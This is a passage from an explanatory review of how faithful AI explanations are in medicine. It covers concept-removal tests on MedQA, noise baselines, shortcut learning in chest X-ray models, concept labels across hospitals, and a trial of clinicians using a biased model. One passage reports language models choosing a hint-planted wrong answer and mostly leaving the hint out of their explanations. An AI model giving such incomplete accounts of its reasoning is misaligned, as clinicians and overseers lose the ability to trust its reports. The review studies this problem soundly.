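| DiGeorge syndrome | No | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | No | Changed | Causal |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60, but two of the three successes do not test a reason. DiGeorge syndrome is the diagnosis the model inferred, and hypoparathyroidism nearly restates the answer it chose. If the case contained neither term, the model received the same question twice and happened to answer differently. If the edit changed the answer options, it removed the answer rather than a reason for it. Without these two concepts, the score is 1/3.

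The heart defect example may not be a clear success either. When the team reworded this question three times, keeping every clinical detail, GPT-4o mini changed its answer once.

The verdict "unused" is also doubtful. The facial features and the heart defect both point to DiGeorge syndrome, so the model could have used both and still reached the same answer with only one. Lithium in pregnancy is a textbook cause of a tricuspid valve defect, one of the wrong options. A careful explanation might mention the lithium to dismiss it, and deleting it would then make the answer more secure.

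The test also covers only cited concepts, so it could not have caught that Claude didn't mention the cheerleader's mental status. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, a follow-up from Matton's group, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation unsound if it cites something that had no effect, and incomplete if it leaves out something that had one. Bolla and colleagues test only for unsoundness.

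### When several clues are enough

Suppose an invented model diagnoses a clot in the lung from four clues: a long flight, a swollen calf, sudden breathlessness and low oxygen. With $n$ clues present it computes

$$\text{log-odds} = 1.5\,n - 2$$

| Clues left | Probability of a clot |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.38 |

Deleting any one clue leaves the answer unchanged, so the model scores 0 out of 4 even though it uses all four clues equally. Matton and colleagues' measure compares probabilities, so it would give each clue an effect of about 0.05. But it would also give each clue zero if every clue were fully sufficient on its own. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mishandle correlated concepts.

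Redundant cues could explain part of the correctness paradox. When many cues in a case support the same answer, a model is more likely to get it right, and deleting one cue is less likely to change its answer. Bolla and colleagues list redundant cues among their study's limitations, and their results fit this explanation. MiniMax scored 0.035 on questions that most models answered correctly and 0.382 on the hardest ones.

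*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a paper on written chains of reasoning, shows that if a model has $k$ independent routes to an answer, each sufficient alone, deleting one step disrupts at most $1/k$ of them. This limits what single removals can find. Deleting clues in groups addresses the problem, as it does for redundant features inside a model. Five concepts make ten pairs and 31 possible groups of any size, which is few enough to test for a short case.

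*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this kind of analysis against a known answer by planting invented words in the Portuguese training data of a text classifier. Some words decided the output alone, some were interchangeable, and some worked only as a pair. The expected pattern appeared in every test item with interchangeable words, but in only 35–38% of the items with a single decisive word and 3–6% of those with a pair. Group deletions may therefore be good at revealing redundancy but poor at distinguishing other arrangements.

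### Answers that change anyway

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Their answers also vary with changes in wording that should not matter. Both effects would make concepts appear causal in Bolla and colleagues' test.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) also gave the same six models 150 MedQA questions with an added phrase about the patient's sex and race.

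| Change to the question | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Cited concept removed | 23.3% |
| Reworded, with the content kept | 22.5% (average of the six models) |
| Sex and race added | 20.3% |

Removing a supposed reason changed the answer about as often as rewording the question did. The comparison in the bottom row is less clean because the added phrase sometimes conflicts with the case. For example, it can mention a 45-year-old before a case about a newborn.

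Randomness alone could produce much of the 23.3%. When the team asked each question ten times, the models gave the same answer in 88% of runs on average. If all the other runs gave one alternative answer, two runs of an unaltered question would disagree

$$2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12 = 21\%$$

of the time. The figure could be as low as 12% if a few questions caused most of the inconsistency. (This assumes that the removal test used the same sampling settings as the repeats.)

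The same arithmetic can reproduce the correctness paradox. If a model gives its most common answer 88% of the time on questions it gets right and 73% of the time on questions it gets wrong, two runs with nothing removed would disagree at rates of 0.21 and 0.39, close to the reported 0.212 and 0.398.

Noise would also create a negative correlation between consistency and the causal score. Bolla and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.466 and conclude that a model which always gives the same answer may be using a stable shortcut. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because the score on MedGemma's least consistent questions was 0.90, while random choice among five options gives at most 0.80 on average. But MedGemma was rarely inconsistent, so there are likely to be few of these questions.

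The paper does not control for any of this. It reports no results from removing uncited concepts, and it does not subtract the disagreement between repeats from the removal score, although that disagreement could have been measured from the ten repeats of each question.

Subtracting is not quite enough, as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show for decisions with two outcomes. Suppose a model chooses an option with probability $p_0$ before an edit and $p_1$ after it. One answer to each version will differ with probability

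$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p_0(1-p_0) + 2p_1(1-p_1)\big] + (p_1 - p_0)^2$$

The bracketed term is each version's disagreement with itself. If deleting a symptom lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.7, this self-disagreement averages 0.30 and the real effect adds only 0.04. A substantial effect can therefore produce a rate of change close to the noise level. The 23.3% figure doesn't show that three quarters of the cited reasons had no effect, or that the remaining quarter had one.

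Noise also varies too much between models to assume a standard value. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran 16 invented clinical cases ten times without changing them, and their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. For five other models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning off random sampling removed the differences in three of four models they ran locally, but a commercially hosted model's decisions still varied between runs.

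In a well-controlled test, the researcher asks the model the unaltered question many times, then asks it equally often with a cited concept deleted and with an uncited concept of similar length deleted. Comparing the three sets of answer probabilities separates the effect of the cited concept from random variation and from the effect of deleting text in general. If deleting cited concepts changes the answers no more than deleting uncited ones, the explanation has not singled out the concepts that affect the answers.

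*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compares the edit under test with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. This comparison can overturn a finding. On 919 MedQA cases, changing the patient's gender altered 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, which would suggest bias if paraphrasing a single sentence had not altered 14.1%.

### Tests on newer models

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. The models had to support each reason with an exact quotation from the case, which the researchers then replaced with "redacted". Requiring quotations avoids the DiGeorge problem, since a model cannot quote words that are not there. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues call this a lower bound on causal influence, because testing one reason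 at a time misses interactions between reasons.

They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. But the two rates have very different denominators, since ChatGPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Its reported figures imply that removals changed about 5% of the right answers to wrong and about 33% of the wrong answers to right, which is equivalent to roughly five answers lost and three gained. Models are also probably less sure of their wrong answers, so those answers would change more easily no matter what was removed.

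A second experiment gave a much clearer result because the researchers introduced the cause themselves, by adding a hint that named a wrong option as correct. The models chose that option 74–85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. The hint's effect is far too large to be noise, so explanations that omit it are incomplete.

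Luo and colleagues propose repairing incomplete explanations by deleting everything the explanation did not cite, asking the model again, and returning the new answer. On non-medical questions with planted hints, this raised the correlation between effects and explanations from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. In medicine it could be dangerous, because if the model does not cite a penicillin allergy, the repair deletes the allergy from the case before the model chooses a drug.

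Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid deletion altogether. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on data that include heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. A model gives a prediction for one patient and explains it. Other language models then guess its prediction for a second real patient who differs in at most two respects, with and without reading the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

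$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise guessers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 33%. The models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations helped guessers predict what they would do. But when Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of the benefit apparently comes from sensible reasoning that another model could have supplied, and little comes from a model's special access to its own workings. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every guesser to the wrong prediction.

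All these tests use multiple-choice questions or yes-or-no predictions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, finds no established equivalent for free-text answers about patients followed over time. The rates also may not apply to the models' successors.

### Missing tests in dementia prognosis

A language model can also explain a prediction that another model made. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studied this with 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and a complete set of tests. One model predicted whether they would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. A standard attribution method calculated how much each type of test contributed, and a language model turned the results into a report for a doctor. Kamalov hid the results of every combination of four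 costly tests (MRI, amyloid PET, spinal fluid and genotype), then restored them to see what they would have changed.

Errors can enter before the language model writes a word. The prediction model needs some substitute for a missing test, and the attribution method can give the substitute credit. Kamalov measures this phantom attribution as

$$\text{PAM} = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} |\varphi_k|}{\sum_{k} |\varphi_k|}$$

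where $\varphi_k$ is the contribution of test $k$ and $M$ is the set of missing tests. Across five ways of handling missing data it averaged 12–23%, and it reached 28–45% with all four tests missing. A report can describe such a table accurately and still give a doctor evidence that nobody collected.

The reports came from three small Qwen2.5 models and from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the newest model to give explanations in any of these studies. The table shows how often they acknowledged a missing test, and how often they were right about whether obtaining it would change the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points:

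| Instructions | Acknowledged: Qwen | Acknowledged: Sonnet | Right about its value: Qwen | Right about its value: Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | 48% | 90% | 39% | 17% |
| Told which tests were missing | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 85% | 95% | 41% | 82% |
| Template, with errors sent back | 84% | 95% | 69% | 99.9% |

The Qwen models usually overstated the value of a missing test, while Sonnet more often wrote that it would make no difference. Either mistake could affect whether a patient has a lumbar puncture. A physician also confirmed that 27 of 50 Qwen reports misstated a fact about the patient or the direction in which a finding moved the risk, and one treated four missing tests as reassuring negative results.

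A clinic could not expect 99.9% accuracy, because the program that sent errors back had access to the hidden test results and checked each claim against them. If a patient has never had the scan, there is no result to restore. A clinic could instead run the prediction model on a range of plausible scan results and report how often the prediction changes.

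## Testing concepts in patients from other hospitals

Clinics mostly use models that somebody else built from other patients' data, so they need to know whether the explanations still hold for their own patients. Developers address this with an external cohort and often report that their results "generalise". Four different things can generalise, and each needs its own test:

| What may carry over | How to test it at the new hospital |
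|---|---|
| The model's accuracy | Run the unchanged model on new patients and compare its outputs with the true diagnoses |
| The meaning of a feature label | Give someone only the label and ask them to predict which new cases activate the feature |
| The association between a concept and a disease | Recalculate how much likelier the disease is in patients with the concept |
| The effect of a concept on the output | Edit or remove the concept in the new patients' data and compare the outputs |

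Unlike the other three, the effect on the output for a given film cannot vary between hospitals, because an unchanged model returns the same output for the same film wherever it runs. The average effect can still vary, because hospitals have different mixes of films. Suppose that adding an effusion raises a model's predicted risk by 0.30 on films from portable machines and by 0.05 on all others. The average effect is then 0.25 at a hospital where 80% of films are portable and 0.10 at one where 20% are.

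### Shortcuts that outside data exposed

Researchers first detected shortcuts in chest X-ray models when accuracy fell on data from other hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new films from these two institutions but 0.815 on films from Indiana.

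The labels recorded pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. About 91% of the films with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without looking at any of them, should have an AUROC of about

$$0.91 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.91 \times 0.20 + 0.09 \times 0.80) \approx 0.86$$

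The bracket covers pairs of films from the same place, which tie and so count half. The rule puts the remaining 2% of pairs in the wrong order, so they add nothing. The rule's measured AUROC was 0.861. The network's AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so much of its 0.931 came from telling the two institutions apart. Another network identified the institution correctly for more than 99.9% of their films, partly from the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right.

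Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, in which 5% of patients always had pneumonia overall. They varied only how the cases were split:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same institutions | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
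| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the institution predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on films from the hospitals it was trained on, and the worse it tended to score on films from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so each figure in the right-hand column could be off by about 0.09. Even so, this experiment is stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have had other causes. For example, Indiana's patients were all outpatients, and Mount Sinai's films were labeled positive even if the radiologist only raised the possibility of pneumonia.

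Early COVID-19 models had a worse version of this problem. Developers often took all their COVID-19 films from one collection and all their other films from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way, and the networks lost half their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when the team counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so differing definitions of "positive" did not cause it.

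A drop in accuracy does not show which cue the model used. The team looked at heatmaps and at films altered by a generative model, and both pointed to the left and right markers, among other things. To test the markers' effect on the output directly, the team then swapped them between a film with COVID-19 and one without. The marker style that was more common among COVID-19 films raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the other style lowered them. Both changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.

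The COVID-19 study also warns against trusting a model just because it does well on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam on those films too, so a model could use either as a shortcut both there and at the original hospitals. The team concludes that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because they showed that some cues carry over but not how much of the accuracy on outside films depended on them.

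### The drain model at two more hospitals

The invented drain model shows why the choice of hospital matters. It flags a film whenever it detects a chest drain, but its developers believe it detects the pleural line. They test it at two new hospitals, each with 200 films that show a pleural line and 800 that don't. As before, 40 of the 800 show a drain. At one hospital, doctors take most X-rays before treatment, so only 20 of the 200 films with a line show a drain. At the other, drains are as common as they were originally.

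| | Original hospital | Few drains | Many drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films with a line that also show a drain | 160 of 200 | 20 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Films with a line that the model flags | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Score of a perfect judge using the label "pleural line" | 87.5% | 57% | 87.5% |
| Odds ratio between the feature and the line | 76 | 2.1 | 76 |
| Causal effect of the line on the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
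| Causal effect of the drain on the output | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

(The odds ratio compares the odds of a pleural line in films that activate the feature with the odds in films that don't. A ratio of 1 means no association.)

If the developers test only at the hospital with many drains, they can truthfully report that the accuracy, the label and the association all held up in an external cohort, even though the explanation is wrong. Testing at the hospital with few drains reveals the error. It also distinguishes the drain model from the invented model that does use the pleural line, because the invented model would flag 80% of these films at all three hospitals.

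The fall to 10% does not prove that the model relies on drains. Doctors at that hospital may use fewer drains because their patients have smaller collapses, and a model that relies on the pleural line would also miss more small collapses. Erasing the drains from the 20 films with both a drain and a collapse would show whether the model relies on them.

### Labels on new data

Text is convenient for testing whether labels keep their meaning. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) studied the search step of systems that answer medical questions. In this step, the system turns questions and documents into vectors and returns the documents closest to the question. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors for CURE, a collection of about 245,000 clinical texts. MedGemma described each feature using the CURE texts that activated it most. They then gave MedGemma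 a description and a text it had not seen, and asked it to estimate the probability that the feature was active.

The correlation between these estimates and the truth was 0.440 on CURE and ranged from 0.226 to 0.334 on five collections not used for training or labelling. The descriptions therefore kept about half to three quarters of their predictive value. The correlations also stayed positive when two other language models made the estimates, so they were not just a result of MedGemma's outputs agreeing with each other.

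Five medical experts did the same task on 30 passages, and their averaged answers were right for 27. This is much better than MedGemma's results, but the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The experts' result shows that people can use the best labels, but it gives little evidence about typical ones.

This search system scores a document by multiplying each feature's activation in the question by its activation in the document, then summing the products, after scaling. Each feature's effect on the score is therefore known exactly for any collection of texts, and only the features' names can be wrong. For a question about which laboratory tests newborns on retinoid drugs need, the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth because it scored higher on "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", although it scored zero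 on "infant health".

Holland and colleagues retested the feature names from their *Glyph* project on CT scans at each new site. Gemini 2.5 Pro named each feature by comparing 20 cases that strongly activated it with 20 that did not. Gemini then received the name and 40 shuffled new cases, half of which activated the feature, and the name passed if Gemini sorted at least 75% of them correctly. Among features from radiology reports, 88.6% of the names passed on new patients at Stanford, the original hospital, compared with 76.6% at a community hospital and 86.7% at the Mayo Clinic.

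Only 52.5% of the CT image features could be interpreted this way. Gemini worked from the radiology reports, so it could not name things that radiologists see but don't routinely mention. When radiologists looked at the scans themselves, they found that one of the features that had failed responded to severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

Passing is not conclusive either, since the wrong label "pleural line" would fail only at the invented hospital with few drains.

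### Associations with later disease

*Glyph*'s main results concern associations. Holland and colleagues started with 4,285 features from the CT scans, reports and laboratory tests of 14,652 Stanford patients, and 141 diseases that might appear one to four years after the scan. For each of the 604,185 pairs they fitted

$$\log \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \alpha + \beta\,\tilde{c}$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the patient later received the diagnosis and $\tilde{c}$ is the feature's activation, measured in standard deviations. The odds ratio $e^{\beta}$ is the factor by which the odds of the disease rise for each standard deviation.

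With so many pairs, thousands would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The team therefore divided 0.05 by the number of pairs, which gives a threshold of about $8.3 \times 10^{-8}$. This left 4,463 associations, all with odds ratios above 1, involving 397 features, which they call concepts. They then looked for the same associations in three groups of patients whose data they had not used:

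| Cohort | Patients | Associations replicated |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at Stanford | 3,667 | 3,095 of 4,463 (69.3%) |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 3,314 of 4,463 (74.3%) |
| Mayo Clinic | 6,085 | 1,701 of 3,109 (54.7%) |

The Mayo figure leaves out the laboratory concepts because fewer than a third of the scans there came with laboratory results. Fewer associations replicated in the new Stanford patients than at the community hospital, even though the Stanford patients are not an external cohort. This is probably because the community hospital had almost five times as many patients, which makes weak associations easier to detect. These percentages therefore depend on cohort size as well as on whether the associations are real.

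An association counted as replicated if it was statistically significant and in the same direction, even if it was much weaker. For cirrhosis and later liver cancer, the odds ratio was 2.45 in the original patients, 1.73 at the community hospital and 1.64 at Mayo.

A concept's label and its disease associations can carry over to other hospitals independently of each other. One image feature is associated with 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other feature, and responds to a pattern around the liver and bile ducts that nobody has yet characterised. Of its associations, 97% replicated at the community hospital and 76% at Mayo. By contrast, the label "metastatic disease" held up at every site, but none of that concept's 32 associations replicated at Mayo. Holland and colleagues suspect that Mayo assigns diagnosis codes differently. If so, the records may differ there while the concept and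 the patients' illnesses are much the same.

#### Adjusting for confounders

Cirrhosis causes both ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and liver cancer, so ascites can predict liver cancer without causing it. To deal with such cases, the team refitted each association as

$$\log \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} = \theta\,T + r(W)$$

Here $T$ is the concept's activation and $W$ is a set of possible confounders: age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol use, smoking and up to ten other concepts. A machine-learning model estimates the function $r$, which can take any shape. The adjusted odds ratio is $e^{\theta}$.

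Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained in the original patients. Of the 68 associations with ascites, 54 disappeared. Six of the nine associations between cirrhosis with varices and liver conditions remained. Hardened arteries on the CT images still predicted dementia, though the odds ratio fell from 2.28 to 1.41. The same finding in the written reports no longer predicted dementia.

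Far more associations replicated at other hospitals than remained after adjustment for confounding, because confounded associations also replicate. For example, cirrhosis causes both ascites and liver cancer, so ascites predicts liver cancer at every hospital.

The 26.8% also depends on which confounders the team allowed. They excluded any concept whose correlation with the tested one was 0.35 or more, to avoid adjusting for the same finding twice or for one of its consequences. When they tested an enlarged spleen, this rule excluded liver disease, which can enlarge the spleen. The association between an enlarged spleen and later liver cancer persisted in all four groups of patients, but weakened when the team deliberately adjusted for cirrhosis and other liver findings. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the threshold and that an association can persist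 after adjustment without being causal.

#### Why this does not explain a classifier

*Glyph* provides good evidence that its concepts help predict disease. Adding ten concepts to the markers already in the medical literature raised the average AUROC across 21 diseases from 0.749 to 0.774. The test patients came from Stanford and the community hospital, and their data had not been used to fit the models.

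But $Y$ in these formulas is a diagnosis in the patient's record, not the output of a model. A hospital's liver cancer classifier could ignore cirrhosis even if cirrhosis predicts liver cancer at every site and the classifier uses the same CT data. Testing whether it does would require changing the cirrhosis feature or the scan and running that classifier again.

An example from *Glyph* shows how an association can mislead readers about a model. For a man with a high predicted risk of chronic kidney disease, one concept for low albumin (a blood protein) with organ dysfunction lowered the prediction, although several other low-albumin concepts are associated with higher odds of the disease in the population. This concept probably has a negative weight to offset others that overlap with it. Anyone who inferred its effect on the prediction from the population data would have got the direction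 wrong.

### One classifier on two sets of slides

Lazard and colleagues do explain particular classifiers, and they checked whether the explanations stay the same on new slides. They had trained the classifiers on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, and scored the explanations against textbook descriptions. They then ran the unchanged classifiers on slides from another public collection, CPTAC, generated new explanations and scored them against the same descriptions:

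| Class | Slides in CPTAC | Classifier's AUROC, TCGA → CPTAC | Explanation's $F_1$, TCGA → CPTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 1,343 (both lung classes) | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.518 → 0.522 |
| Lung squamous cell carcinoma | | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.492 → 0.575 |
| Basal-like breast cancer | 261 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 0.524 → 0.310 |
| Colon cancer, unstable DNA repeats | 73 | 0.97 → 0.80 | 0.429 → 0.270 |

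The lung explanations were stable, and the rise for squamous cell carcinoma is small enough to be due to chance. The breast and colon explanations became clearly worse. Random terms had scored 0.23 for basal-like breast cancer, so 0.310 is a weak match. In one pair of runs, the TCGA explanation mentioned solid sheets of abnormal cells and many immune cells, as the textbook does. The CPTAC explanation listed dead fat tissue, bacteria and occasional fungi instead.

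The classifier's weights were fixed, so apart from chance differences in wording, any change in the explanation between the two collections must come from the slides, either because the tissue differs or because the vision-language model processes it differently. Lazard and colleagues suggest that small cohorts may not contain everything in the textbook description, and that these two cancers are harder to recognise by eye. Consistent with this account, explanations of breast classifiers trained on CPTAC itself scored only 0.12.

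The stable lung scores support the plausibility of the explanations, which match textbook descriptions on both sets of slides. But the scores would be just as stable if the classifiers relied on some other cue that accompanies keratin or glands in both collections.

### Choosing an external cohort

An external cohort can reveal a shortcut when the correlation between the shortcut and the finding does not hold in that cohort. A hospital's distance is a poor guide to whether it does. The developers of the drain model would learn nothing about its reliance on drains from a hospital on another continent that drains collapsed lungs just as promptly, but they could quickly detect it by testing the model in their own emergency department, where patients arrive untreated.

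Developers need a list of suspected cues before they choose a cohort, and a way to check which of those cues correlate with the diagnosis in it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checks cues with classifiers that each detect one known cue. If such a classifier can separate the COVID-19 films in a dataset from the others, the cue predicts the label. Differences in sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers free tools that profile a large collection and pick out films for manual review. Neither approach can rule out a cue that nobody has thought to look for.

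The number that matters is how many films show the finding without the cue, or the cue without the finding. The invented hospital with few drains has 220 of them, and the other two have 80 each. A handful can be enough. The model that reads the pleural line flags 80% of films with a line and no drain, so the chance that it would miss five in a row is

$$0.2^5 = 0.0003$$

whereas the drain model misses all of them. Thousands of films with both a line and a drain would not separate the two models at all. This also means that developers should look for such films in their own data before asking another hospital for help.

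Everything else should differ as little as possible. If the new hospital also has milder cases, older scanners and another way of recording diagnoses, nobody can tell which of these caused a drop in accuracy. Selecting patients can often reduce such differences, as Zech and colleagues did when they changed the split of pneumonia cases but kept the overall rate fixed.

It also helps to write down in advance what each explanation predicts. At the hospital with few drains, the model should flag 10% of the films with a pleural line if it relies on drains and 80% if it relies on the line. A result of 45% would fit neither prediction. The model might use both cues, or it might use only the line and often miss smaller collapses, and the developers would have to edit the films to tell which.

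## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong model

In the invented drain example, we know the true explanation because the model's formula is given. Researchers can come close to knowing it for a real network by planting a shortcut in the training images. They can then check whether an explanation reveals the shortcut and whether people who read the explanation notice it.

### Planted shortcuts

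In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. Each cue was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, which the network sorted by bone age, they put the tag "MGH" on the images of children who had not reached puberty.

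To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{network chooses the cue's class once the cue is added})$$

Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue. Networks that scored below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as normal.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. They also compared the two kinds of network using only clinical concepts, as a developer who had never thought of tags would, and found no detectable difference. A difference may still exist, but it is hard to see how a tag would show up in a list of scores for anatomical findings.

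Heatmaps failed differently, by highlighting the tag even when the network ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of the hand X-rays with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal networks.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend various classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew which cues to look out for and others did not. These are the median answers:

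| Explanation | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Shortcut, not warned | Shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People rejected the faulty classifier only if they had been warned and had seen TCAV scores. The classifiers in this part of the study identified dog breeds, so we can infer little from the result about how radiologists would do with X-rays. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

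### Learned shortcuts and merely correlated ones

An audit can also wrongly indicate that a model relies on a shortcut. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on images of skin lesions, then pasted a microscope lens into some of the melanoma images they used to audit it. The network had never seen the lens in training, so it could not have learned to rely on it. But as the lens became more common among the melanomas, a linear probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it. The scores from concept activation vectors were high throughout.

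Their own method, ICON, asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the diagnosis:

1. Find the weighted mix of concepts that varies most closely with the activations. Remove it and look for the next one.
2. Rank the concepts in each mix by weight. The top concept gets credit for everything it can explain, and each later one only for what is left.
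3. Report the remainder as unexplained, so that all the shares add up to one:

$$\sum_k \text{importance}(c_k) + \text{unexplained} = 1$$

The invented drain model shows what this can and can't do. Its activations hold only $D$, and on the original 1,000 films the correlation between drains and pleural lines is 0.75. If the investigators list both concepts, the drain explains everything and the line gets nothing, which is correct. If they list only the line, it gets $0.75^2 = 56\%$ of the credit and 44% is unexplained. The 44% warns them that something is missing from the list but doesn't tell them to look for drains. (This leaves out the diagnosis, which ICON would normally include.)

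In Rane and colleagues' tests, ICON assigned less than 1% importance to the lens when the network had not learned it. When they planted the lens in the training data, its importance to the output rose from about 0 to 43% as it became more frequent among the melanomas. They also tested a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people by brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. After they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to guessing. The retraining is stronger evidence that the network had relied on sex, because ICON's analysis is only observational. Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with targeted tests.

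*S²COPE* (2026) generates concepts automatically, so that it can find cues nobody has listed. In one collection of skin images, coloured calibration patches tend to appear next to benign lesions. The method produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" although nobody had given it names or labels for the patches. The researchers then used patch labels to choose which concepts to filter on, removed the matching images and retrained the classifier. Adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant lesion caused an error 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% afterwards, so the classifier evidently still relied on the patches.

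Some newer bottleneck models, such as *AnyBottle* (2026), learn to imitate an existing model. *AnyBottle* warns that a faithful imitation may reproduce the original's shortcut without exposing it. An automated agent names *AnyBottle*'s concepts, so it could label a drain as a lung finding.

### Clinicians and a biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

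Each participant was due to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for instance, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps. For the biased model these highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

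| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model and heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But even a 7.2-point benefit would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

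The heatmaps for the biased model correctly showed that it relied on areas outside the lungs, which should have made readers suspicious. However, readers had to work out for themselves that the model was treating a highlighted bone as a sign of old age. An explanation that named the patient's age might have been easier to reject, but the trial tested only heatmaps.

### Explanations that make bad advice more convincing

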